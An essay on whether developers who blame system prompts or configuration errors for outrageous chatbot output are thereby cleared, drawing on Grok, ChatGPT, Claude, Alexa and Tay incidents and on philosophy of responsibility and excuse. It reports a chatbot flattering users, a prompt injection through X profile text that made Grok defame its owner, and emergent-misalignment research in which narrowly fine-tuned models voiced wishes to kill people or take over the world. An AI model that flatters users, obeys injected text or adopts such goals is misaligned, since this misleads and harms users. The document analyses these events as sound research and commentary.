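# Whether blaming a system prompt or configuration error exonerates a developer's values

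## How a chatbot is configured and what companies have blamed

A chatbot's developer chooses the text the model learns from, the kinds of answers that training rewards, and the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. When the chatbot publishes something politically outrageous, the developer often blames a mistake in those instructions or the surrounding code and says the output does not reflect the company's values. Whether this "error explanation" clears the company depends partly on how such mistakes happen.

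On May 14, 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, about the statistics of the shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered and then discussed attacks against white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Newsday (2025) reported similar replies to questions about video games and a streaming service. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, which it said "violated xAI's internal policies and core values." The computer scientist Jen Golbeck, who had prompted the same talking points with a photo from a dog show, had already guessed that someone hard-coded the reply and misjudged how often it would come up. Both accounts attribute the replies to a person who edited the bot's instructions, but while xAI described the edit as a breach of company rules,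 Golbeck said the episode showed how easily the people in charge of a chatbot can manipulate its version of the truth.

### From training data to reply

The earliest influence on a chatbot's answer is the first training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Developers make choices even at this stage. Snoswell points out in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that OpenAI showed its early model GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets, because it considered Wikipedia higher quality. Much of the remaining text comes from the open internet and includes hate speech. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was therefore not surprised that Grok could produce toxic content, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started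 calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT, in which the model first trains on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then produces its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI chooses the signals and their weights, balancing correctness and safety against, for example, whether users like the answer. Other companies write their preferences into guidance for human raters. In its guidance, xAI told raters to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture," according to a Business Insider investigation that Snoswell cites.

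After post-training, a model's weights stay fixed until the next version. The configuration is everything the developer sets around them. The part companies cite most often in public apologies is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that the model reads along with the user's words. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the documentation for the chatbot Claude, explains that the prompt supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. The prompt of September 1, 2026, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), opens with facts about the company's products in case a user asks, and later instructs Claude to avoid the word "genuinely."

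Ordinary software combines the stored prompt with other text to build each request to the model. It picks the instructions for the product in use, adds blocks for enabled features, and includes the conversation so far. A bug in this software can change the model's behavior even if nobody has changed the wording of the prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes one such bug. Engineers wanted to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but their code cleared it again on every later turn, and the company's coding assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and finding the cause took more than a week.

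The same software may add material from outside the company, such as search results, the posts above the user's question, or notes from earlier chats. The user's own words come last. Instructions from these sources can conflict, so developers train the model to rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a scheme in which some of the company's rules are fixed and others are defaults that a user, or a business building on the model, may override. The model then generates its reply word by word, and a filter may block the result before anyone sees it.

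| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What trace the change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Research staff who choose the data | Months | New weights, usually under a new model name; the data lists mostly stay private |
| Post-training | Staff who write the rating guidance and set the rewards | Weeks to months | A new version, sometimes with a thin release note |
| System prompt | Any employee with permission to edit it | Minutes | Exact wording and time in an internal log, if the company keeps one; a few companies publish the text |
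| Assembly code | Software engineers | Minutes to hours | An entry in the company's private code history |
| Added posts and search results | Anyone who can publish where the system looks | Seconds | Often public posts, but only company logs show which ones the system fetched |
| User's words | The user | At once | The conversation |
| Output filter | Engineering and safety staff | Minutes for a simple rule, longer for a trained filter | A refused or missing reply; the rule itself is rarely public |

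Outsiders can inspect very little of a chatbot's configuration. As of November 2025, Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their leading systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anyone can compare versions of a published prompt line by line, as the programmer Simon Willison routinely does. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he described a long new section on lyrics that appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He doubted that this was a coincidence. The timing of an edit can suggest a motive, but it does not prove one on its own.

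But a published prompt may not be the one that ran. Anthropic states that it publishes only one version of the core prompt, for some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that July was missing from the company's published prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand.

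### Why a prompt edit outruns retraining

A prompt edit takes effect quickly because it does not change the model's weights. The developer's servers load a stored copy of the prompt into each new conversation, so an edit saved at noon can affect every chat started at 12:05. To get the same effect through training, staff must gather examples or adjust rewards, train the model, test it and load the new weights onto the servers. A single edit can also reach a very large number of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, when OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that one default personality could not suit them all.

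OpenAI used both routes that month after releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Staff could see the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours even though no training was needed.

The company's account of the cause also changed. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI first wrote that it had launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects," a remark preserved in Willison's (2025) *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. Within days, OpenAI published a longer analysis that blamed post-training. It said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check, and it mentioned the system prompt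 only as a quick fix. Both may have contributed, since the old prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone, but anyone who read only the first account would have blamed the wrong cause or, at best, one of two causes.

System prompts can also compensate for weaknesses in training. In its 2026 report on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic said that some responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that updates to the system prompt on its own website had largely fixed the problem. Those updates do not apply to businesses that connect to the model directly, so the same model can behave worse in one product than in another.

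Companies use safeguards because an edit is so quick to make. In review, a change must pass checks, such as approval by a second engineer, before it reaches users. In a staged release, staff give the change to a small share of users and watch what happens before releasing it more widely. A rollback restores the previous version, which is possible only if someone kept that version and knows which change to undo.

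None of these is foolproof. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to its coding assistant's prompt that capped most final answers at 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later ran ablations, removing one line at a time to see its effect, and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. It then committed to testing every change to that prompt broadly and to gradually releasing any change that might make the model less capable.

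OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before launching its overly flattering update, but some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Managers knew about this warning and released the update anyway because trial users seemed to like it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic could truthfully say that a bad change got past review, but Anthropic's tests missed the fault, whereas OpenAI's testers partly noticed one and the company overruled them.

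### One added sentence

In an invented case, a city runs a chatbot that answers questions about public services. Its two-sentence system prompt tells it to answer from the documents supplied and to be brief. A resident asks whether the new bus lane on Mill Street has made traffic worse. The code that assembles the prompt attaches a traffic count, which shows car trips taking 4% longer and bus trips 12% less time, and three furious posts from residents, one claiming that the council hates drivers. The chatbot replies that cars are slightly slower and buses clearly faster.

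Then an employee who finds the bot stiff adds a third sentence: "Match the tone of the posts you are shown." The weights, the question and the documents are unchanged, but the model chooses each word by how probable it is given all the text so far, and the new sentence makes angry words more probable. Suppose the chance of a reply that begins "Yes, and drivers are right to be furious" rises from one in a thousand to one in three. If the model begins that way, it chooses later words to fit that opening, and a resident reads on the city's website that the council hates drivers.

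Deleting the new sentence brings back the calm answer, and so does keeping the sentence and deleting the three posts. An ablation that removes only lines of the prompt will correctly identify the sentence as a cause, but the sentence had its effect only in combination with the posts and a model that had learned to write angry prose. The employee could hardly have predicted the outcome from the wording. As Hall told NPR about Grok, "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts."

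This employee had no opinion about bus lanes. If the added sentence had been "The council is at war with drivers; bring it up when people ask about traffic," the reply might have been almost identical, and only someone with access to the edit could have told the two cases apart.

### The forms the explanation takes

Companies that blame a chatbot's configuration have given three kinds of explanation. The first is a bad prompt edit, in which staff changed the instructions in the ordinary course of work and misjudged the effect, as McLaughlin said of ChatGPT's flattery. The second is an employee who changed the instructions without approval. xAI gave this explanation in May 2025 and, as Newsday noted, had also given it in February, when Grok's instructions had it censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. The third is old code left running. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed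 an update that had brought deprecated code (code marked for retirement that can still run) back into use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

Musk has also blamed users and training data for Grok's answers. In November 2025, after Grok had lavished praise on him, he alleged an attack by users, though Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* described the questions as seemingly straightforward. In June 2025, complaining about Grok answers he disliked, he wrote in a post quoted by Axios that there was "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data.

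## What a developer's values are and what would clear them

When a company blames a bad edit, a rogue employee or old code, it denies that its values produced the output. Whether the denial is true depends on what "the company's values" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "the company's values"

Stated values are what a company says it stands for, in published principles, a usage policy or a page for job applicants. xAI seems to have meant these in May 2025, when it said that the edit to Grok's prompt broke its policies and core values. Critics who distrust a chatbot's owner are usually thinking of what its founder and senior managers want the product to do, whether or not they have written it down.

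A company's revealed priorities are the ones it shows through its spending, safeguards and trade-offs. If a firm assigns forty people to releasing features and one to testing them, it has ranked speed above testing, whatever it claims on its website. Staff also share assumptions that go unwritten because nobody at the company disputes them, such as which political opinions count as neutral and which jokes are harmless. Employees rely on these assumptions in hundreds of small decisions about how a chatbot should talk.

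In an invented incident, a company runs a news chatbot, and its published principles promise equal respect for supporters of every party. Shortly before an election, a product manager asks for livelier answers, and an engineer adds the line "Be funny about politics" to the prompt. Company rules require a second engineer to approve any prompt edit, but managers have let teams skip this step for months because it delays releases. A few colleagues try the new version, see it mock a small farmers' party's voters as stupid, laugh, and go back to work. The next morning, thousands of users get similar answers. The chief executive, who has spent a year courting rural customers, has the line removed within an hour and announces that the answers do not reflect the company's values.

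If she means the published principles, she is right, because the answers contradict them. Her emails would also clear the leadership, since they show that she wanted those voters as customers. The priorities shown by the company's choices are harder to defend. Release after release, managers chose to save a day rather than have a second person read each edit. That shows they preferred speed to care, but the skipped reviews alone don't show political bias.

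The laughter of her colleagues is better evidence of bias. They saw the insult on their screens and did not treat it as a fault. We would expect this reaction from people who share a low opinion of the party's voters, but also from tired people who assumed somebody else would fix the wording. The laughter therefore does not settle whether the staff were biased, and neither do the chief executive's emails, which are evidence only about her.

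### How an organization can have aims

Leaders' aims and staff assumptions belong to people, but it is less obvious how an organization itself could value anything. In 1979, the philosopher Peter French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who may decide what and policies that determine when a decision counts as the corporation's own. When employees carry out corporate policy through that structure, he thought, the corporation acts for its own reasons, even if the employees have different private ones. On this account, an edit is the company's act if staff approve it in the normal way, but not if someone makes it against the rules. The word "unauthorized" matters so much in a company's apology because it implies that the edit was not the company's act.

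French's account has a problem when a company's written rules differ from its practice. In the invented company, the written rule required a second approval, but staff routinely skipped it. If only the written rule counted, a company could disown almost anything its staff habitually did.

List and Pettit (2011) also argue in *Group agency* that some groups are agents over and above their members. List (2019) sets out what agency requires in a later chapter, *Group Responsibility*. An agent must have some representation of how things are, some goal for how they should be, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue that goal. Even a thermostat can meet this definition, because it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on. A company meets it in a far more complex way when its managers collect sales figures, set targets and change the product to reach them.

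List uses the example of a three-judge court to answer the objection that these are simply the managers' own beliefs and goals. The court must decide whether someone is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid.

| Question before the court | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do the act? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
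| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on each of the three questions and bases its verdict on the majority answers, it must find the person liable, even though every judge thinks the person is not. Three managers could release a chatbot in the same way. If they vote separately on whether it is lawful, tested and wanted, and each votes no on a different question, every question passes two to one and the chatbot is released against the judgment of all three.

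A thermostat is an agent in List's sense, but it isn't responsible for what it does. He argues that to be fit to bear responsibility, an agent must also be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on those judgments, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and have control over what it chooses. A company can meet these conditions if people have organized it with suitable procedures.

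List describes the 1987 sinking of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, in which almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that this doesn't make the company itself responsible, because there may be harms for which no one is morally responsible. For example, if pedestrians in a town center cause a stampede through a freak coincidence, people get hurt but nobody has done wrong. List thinks the ferry company differs from the crowd only if it meets the conditions for responsibility.

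Other philosophers deny that groups have attitudes at all. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, called talk of group attitudes "plainly metaphorical." In his view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. List concedes that the working class may be too loosely organized to be an agent. But he replies that social scientists cannot explain the behavior of firms and states without attributing goals to them, and that this gives us some reason to think the goals are real. Quinton's defenders could answer that a detailed enough account of the managers and their incentives would explain the same behavior. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* also rejects the idea that companies are moral agents, and blames that idea for the weakness of the corporate responsibility movement.

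A company that offers the error explanation cannot make much use of this objection, because saying that an output does not reflect its values implies that it has values. If Quinton is right, the company and its critics must both restate their claims as claims about what particular people wanted and knew. List would ask about those people anyway. He thinks individuals can share responsibility for a group's conduct because they carried it out, authorized it or designed the organization. A company that dismisses the engineer who made an edit has addressed only the first kind of responsibility.

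### Excuse, justification and the two donkeys

Suppose a company, or someone in it, did produce the offensive output. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways to answer such an accusation. People who justify an act admit doing it and argue that it was right, sensible or at least permissible. People who excuse an act admit that it was bad but argue that it is unfair to say flatly that they did it. Someone who drops a tea tray might justify it by saying that a quarrel was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

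If the invented company had said that voters are fair game for satire, it would have been justifying the chatbot's answers, which means accepting them as its own and having to defend them on their merits. A company that says this and later blames a faulty edit weakens its excuse, because its first statement is evidence that someone there approved of the answers.

Austin listed several grounds for objecting to the bald statement that "X did A," and the companies' explanations fit them fairly well:

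- It may be unfair to say that X did it, because somebody nudged or influenced him. A company that blames an unauthorized employee makes a similar point, treating the employee as someone other than itself.
- The act may have been partly accidental, as when old code starts running again.
- X may have been doing something quite different, with A only incidental to it. OpenAI's staff wanted ChatGPT to please its users and released a flatterer.

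Companies tend to use "mistake" and "accident" interchangeably, but Austin thought that they differ, and he illustrated the difference with two stories. In both, two neighbors keep donkeys in the same field, and one decides to shoot his own. In the first, he shoots the donkey he aims at, then finds that it was his neighbor's. In the second, he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he kills his neighbor's. Austin asked how the man should apologize in each case, and left readers to answer. Most would say that he shot the first donkey by mistake and the second by accident. The first time he was wrong about whose donkey he was aiming at, while the second time he was right but something came between his aim and the result.

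The same difference arises with prompts. If an engineer edits the live prompt, believing it to be a test copy, she has made a mistake. If she correctly edits the test copy but a fault in the release software sends it to the public, that is an accident. An investigator would assess the mistake by asking what the engineer believed and how easily she could have checked, and the accident by asking what went wrong in the software and whether anyone should have expected it. Real incidents can involve both. In *Shooting a donkey*, Rudrum (2013) tests Austin's distinction against Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a fatal accident leads to a mistake that shapes the plot. Rudrum observes that Austin's distinctions are not always clear opposites.

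In both stories the man meant to kill a donkey, so his excuse covers which animal died but not his decision to shoot one. Likewise, if the engineer's test copy contained a paragraph of political abuse, the faulty release explains why the public saw its effects, but not why anybody wrote it. She may have had a harmless reason, such as checking whether a filter would catch the abuse, but the company would need to provide separate evidence of that.

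Austin also warned that few excuses clear a person completely. Most get us only "out of the fire into the frying pan." Someone who has broken a dish may have no better defense than clumsiness, which is itself a criticism. *Responsibility for mistakes* discusses the plea "Yes, I broke your vase, but I didn't mean to," in which the speaker admits causing the damage and denies full moral responsibility, but is still partly responsible. If the invented company answers a charge of political malice by showing that nobody reviewed the edit, it gives people a different reason to criticize it.

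### What an excuse shows about regard for others

A good excuse matters even though it doesn't undo any harm, and Strawson (1963) explained why in *Freedom and Resentment*. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will normally resent the contempt far more. Strawson argued that people demand some degree of goodwill or regard from one another and resent its absence. An excuse removes resentment by showing that the injury was compatible with the regard the injured person was owed.

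Passing this test is harder than proving that nobody meant harm. Strawson grouped indifference with contempt and malevolence, and Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, likewise says that such feelings respond to indifferent will, among other things. In the invented incident, the chief executive can show that she wished the farmers' party no ill. Its voters could reply that nobody at the company cared enough about them to read the edit. To answer them, she would need evidence of concern from before the incident, such as tests in which staff asked the chatbot about each party's supporters.

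Strawson also distinguished pleas such as "He didn't mean to" and "He hadn't realized" from pleas such as "He's only a child." Others can still demand regard from a person who did not realize what he was doing. They do not demand it from a child, whom they train or manage instead. Gary Watson later called the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. A company that says chatbots are new and nobody can fully control them comes close to claiming an exemption. If what it says is true, customers have less reason to resent the company, but regulators have more reason to supervise it.

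Asking for forgiveness is different from offering an excuse. In Strawson's account, a person who asks to be forgiven partly admits that others could properly resent the attitude behind the act, and renounces that attitude for the future. A developer apologizes in this way by saying, "We put speed ahead of checking, and we were wrong to." Saying "We are sorry about the bug" expresses regret for the result without admitting anything about the company's attitude.

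### Expressing a value and answering for an act

"This does not reflect our values" is a claim about what an act expresses. Watson argued in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that what an act expresses is only half of responsibility. According to Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on her for it.

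Watson was responding to Susan Wolf, who thought that tracing an act to someone's "real self" gives only a superficial kind of responsibility, since a terrible childhood might have formed that self. Watson replied that such an act still reveals something morally important about the person. But he agreed that such a childhood might make it unfair to hold her fully accountable, because sanctions are unfair unless people have "a reasonable opportunity to avoid incurring them" (quoted in The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a philosophy student's notes on the paper). So an act can express someone's values without leaving her open to full blame.

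A company that controls its chatbot's prompt and can test an edit before release usually has an opportunity to avoid the outcome. Its position is nearly the opposite of the one in Wolf's example, because it could easily have avoided the outcome but denies that the outcome expressed anything about the company.

If the company's denial is true, critics who blame it must still identify some fault, on Watson's view, though not necessarily the one they first alleged. This is because he treated accountability blame as a response to faults that people have already attributed to the agent. A company without any political bias may have been careless, although philosophers disagree about whether carelessness reveals what someone values. Reis-Dennis (2017) goes further in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, arguing that anger and resentment can be justified even when an act discloses nothing significant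 about the agent's values or will. If he is right, the company could deserve blame even if "this does not reflect our values" is entirely true.

The Fourth Heaven doubts that Watson can neatly separate judging people from holding them to account, since we blame the dead even though no sanction can hurt them. The separation is easier to see with companies, because a regulator may fine a firm for failing to test its product without deciding whether the firm dislikes farmers.

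### From intention to blameless accident

A developer who says "We did not intend this" may still have been reckless or negligent. *J L Austin on excuses* gives the example of a man who digs a trench across a road to bring rainwater to his geraniums. He does not intend anyone to have an accident, and may never have imagined one, but he is no less responsible when somebody is hurt. He was reckless if he thought of passing cyclists and dug anyway, and negligent if they never crossed his mind.

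Courts have their own versions of these categories, but four positions are enough for moral purposes. They apply to the harmful output rather than the edit, because almost every prompt edit is intentional.

| Position | What was in people's minds | Evidence that moves a case there |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Someone wanted the output | An instruction that asks for it; messages that state the aim; the same instruction returning after its removal |
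| Recklessness | Someone noticed a serious risk and ran it without good reason | Warnings, bad test results or a similar earlier incident that the decision-makers knew about before release |
| Negligence | Nobody noticed the risk, but reasonable care would have revealed it | An ordinary check that the company skipped and that exposes the fault when someone runs it afterward |
| Blameless accident | People took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the output | Records of sound checks that the edit passed; a fault that appears only in conditions nobody had reason to test |

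As described, the invented incident falls between negligence and recklessness. The managers skipped a check that would probably have caught the insult, and some employees saw the insult before release, although it is unclear whether they recognized it as a risk. Suppose an investigator finds a message in which one of those employees warned the product manager that the bot was abusing farmers, and the manager replied that they could fix it after the weekend. The case would then clearly be one of recklessness, even though the prompt and the answers are unchanged. If the manager's original request was to make the farmers' party look stupid, the case would be one of intention, at least for the manager. The chief executive's quick correction would still be evidence that she did not share his aim.

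The company would have a good claim to a blameless accident if a second engineer had reviewed the line and tried it on several hundred political questions without seeing an insult, and if the abuse had come from a news article that the chatbot retrieved overnight and imitated. The claim also requires that nobody had reason to expect the chatbot to copy abuse from the articles it retrieved. A good reason for taking a risk also counts in the company's favor. Engineers who skip a political test because they are rushing to stop the bot from giving dangerous medical advice may be justified in doing so, even though the resulting insult was bad.

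Two of the real incidents described above fall at different points on the scale. Anthropic's 100-word limit on its coding assistant's answers was close to a blameless accident, although a critic could argue that it was negligent, because the company could have run its broader tests before the release rather than after. OpenAI's flattering update was closer to recklessness, because managers overrode their testers' unease. But that unease was vague, and it would count much more against OpenAI if the testers had said that the model was encouraging impulsive plans.

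It can be hard to tell whether a company noticed a risk, because one employee may know about it while another approves the release. List's condition about information helps because it is met if the agent had the relevant information or reasonable access to it. If a tester recorded the insult in a report that the approving manager could have opened, the company had access, and the manager's ignorance is a weak excuse. If the manager had told testers to stop sending such reports because they slowed releases, his ignorance would be evidence of recklessness.

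## The argument that a configuration error says nothing about intent

A company that blames a configuration error usually announces only its conclusion, that the output does not reflect its values. Written out in full, the reasoning has three premises:

1. Nobody with authority over the product's values chose the change.
2. The fault lay in the configuration, not in the model or the company's aims.
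3. A result that nobody chose or foresaw is no evidence of anybody's values.

Therefore, the failure is no evidence of the company's values.

The first premise rules out a manager having ordered or approved the edit. xAI relied on this premise in February 2025, when a cofounder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change, according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). The second rules out the possibility that the edit merely exposed a slant the model had learned in training. The third connects these facts to the developer's values.

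The argument has a gap because its third premise covers only results that nobody foresaw, and neither of the other premises mentions foresight. A manager who had no part in an edit may still have known that such edits reached the public without anyone reading them first. To complete the argument, the company must add that nobody in charge saw the failure coming. OpenAI could not easily have said this about the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, because managers had heard their testers' doubts.

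The next three sections examine the premises in order. Grok's failures in February and May 2025 help assess whether anyone in authority chose the change. Its praise of Hitler in July 2025 helps assess whether the fault lay only in the configuration. Google's Gemini images of 2024 help assess whether an unwanted result can still be evidence of values, given that people choose how much to test and review.

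### Why the argument is reasonable

A choice is evidence of what someone values because the person preferred one option to another. If a hospital's software mixes up two address lists and sends four hundred patients the wrong appointment letters, nobody at the hospital preferred that outcome, so the error is not evidence of the hospital's opinion of those patients. Similarly, when a chatbot produces a political insult, no employee wrote the sentence, and usually none saw it before the user did. The insult seems different from the letters only because it reads like somebody's opinion.

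The public also sees a very unusual sample of a chatbot's replies. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million replies a day and one in ten million is politically outrageous. That makes ten outrageous replies a day, and a single screenshot is enough for a news story. A company with no political aims could easily have a failure rate like this, and readers who saw only the screenshots would think the chatbot talked this way all the time.

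OpenAI made a similar argument about training in February 2023, after users complained of political bias in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) accepted that many complaints about the chatbot's answers were valid. It also published part of the guidelines for the human reviewers who rated possible answers. The guidelines told reviewers not to favor any political group, and OpenAI said that any biases that emerged anyway "are bugs, not features."

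OpenAI compared training its model to training a dog rather than to ordinary programming, because the model generalizes from reviewers' ratings to questions that nobody at the company has considered. The chatbot may well lean one way, therefore, even if every manager wants it to be neutral.

Publishing the guidelines let outsiders compare ChatGPT's answers with a written standard, which made this a better excuse than a bare denial. But the excuse does not fit the second premise, because a bias that comes from training is in the model. OpenAI was therefore relying on the claim that nobody had chosen the bias. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff attitudes might get in through its reviewers, whose backgrounds it considered a potential source of bias, and it was working to share demographic information about them.

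OpenAI later set out its intentions at greater length in the Model Spec, its public framework for how its models should behave. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's product lead for model behavior, told Fox News that the document makes the intended behavior clear so that everyone can understand and then debate it. She still called some unwanted behavior "bugs". That explanation addresses the criticism that ChatGPT departs from the standard, but not the criticism that the standard itself is biased, because OpenAI chose the standard.

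### Alexa's missing override

In early September 2024, a viral video showed Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, refusing to give reasons to vote for Donald Trump but giving them for Kamala Harris. Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon about a widespread belief among conservatives that companies like Amazon favor liberal causes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham: Amazon Alexa's Political Bias Is Election Interference*. Amazon called the answers an error that it had promptly fixed, according to Fox Business's *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship*. Representative Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked the company to explain.

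Amazon then briefed the committee's staff, and an unnamed person familiar with the briefing described it in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*. Alexa answered certain questions with manual overrides, which are fixed replies written by Amazon's information team. Alexa told anyone who asked for reasons to vote for Trump or Joe Biden that it could not promote a specific party or candidate. The team had not written an override for Harris because few users asked about her. Between July 21, when she entered the race, and September 2, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the video appearing and added an override within two.

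This account comes from one source relaying what Amazon said about itself, but it is plausible. The overrides covered Biden, the Democrats' expected candidate until July 21. A team that wanted to help the Democrats would have had little reason to stop Alexa from praising him.

The missing override explains why Alexa answered the question about Harris, but not what it said. One answer called her "a female of color with a comprehensive plan to address racial injustice." Alexa's answers might have been just as favorable about any candidate without an override. Amazon could have checked by turning off Trump's override on a test copy and asking the same question about him. Equally favorable reasons to vote for him would have shown that the override accounted for the difference, while criticism would have shown that it had been concealing a bias.

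Amazon's staff also made a choice, though a less sinister one than Amazon's critics suspected. They wrote overrides for the candidates people asked about most, which saved effort but left Harris without one for about six weeks. Amazon apologized to the committee's staff and admitted it had not met its own standard for avoiding political bias. It has since audited the system and added overrides for all candidates and some other election questions.

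### When outsiders supply the words

The claim that nobody in authority chose an output is easiest to believe when outsiders supplied the offensive words. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it was posting abuse. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to provoke it, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

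The next day Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, published a fuller account, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee also blamed a coordinated attack and said the tweets did not represent what the company stood for. But he added that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing such an attack.

Lee's account is a better excuse than the first one because it does not blame users for everything. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and tested Tay under stress, which is evidence of care. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot used by some 40 million people in China. These preparations show that the company expected some kind of abuse. The remaining question is whether it was negligent not to expect this kind, and Lee more or less conceded that it was. Users also did not write everything Tay posted. eWeek reported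 that Tay began by parroting them and ended up generating racially and politically charged conversations of its own.

Grok had a simpler failure in August 2026. Users on X discovered that the chatbot would repeat text from their profiles. It then falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, an outsider puts text where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction.

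This is perhaps the clearest example in the argument's favor. Nobody would conclude that xAI wanted its chatbot to defame Musk. An output therefore doesn't always reveal its developer's values, and a critic who infers xAI's politics from some other Grok post needs evidence beyond the post itself. But the excuse covers less than it seems to. The users wrote the words, but xAI's software gave the model access to their profiles, and xAI was responsible for deciding how far the model should rely on their contents.

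The "glitch" explanation came from Grok, and a chatbot's account of its own failure is a generated reply that can be wrong like any other. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models described their own politics as centrist, but their answers to individual political propositions placed them on the libertarian left. Grok's explanation therefore adds very little evidence about whether profile text caused the posts. An engineer with access to the logs could establish that.

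### Narrow changes with broad effects

The public could see what caused the trouble with Tay and Grok. A company has more difficulty defending itself when it made the change itself and says nobody expected the result. The best experimental support for this claim is research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then began expressing a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world in response to unrelated questions, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training examples. Models trained on secure code instead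 did not show the effect.

The rate of misaligned replies depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of replies were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers selected afterward because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance, the figure was 6%. The lower number is the fairer measure, but it would still be alarming in a product with millions of users.

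Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank. They also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona," that became stronger after the bad training. When they strengthened this pattern in the original model, it misbehaved too. When they weakened it in the retrained models, those models behaved better. The narrow training seems to have amplified something the model had already learned, which would explain why the effects spread so widely. It may also explain why the damage was easy to undo. After the insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehavior.

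The effect can also be large in a small model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. More than 95% of the model's answers were acceptable before this training, and more than 40% were misaligned afterward.

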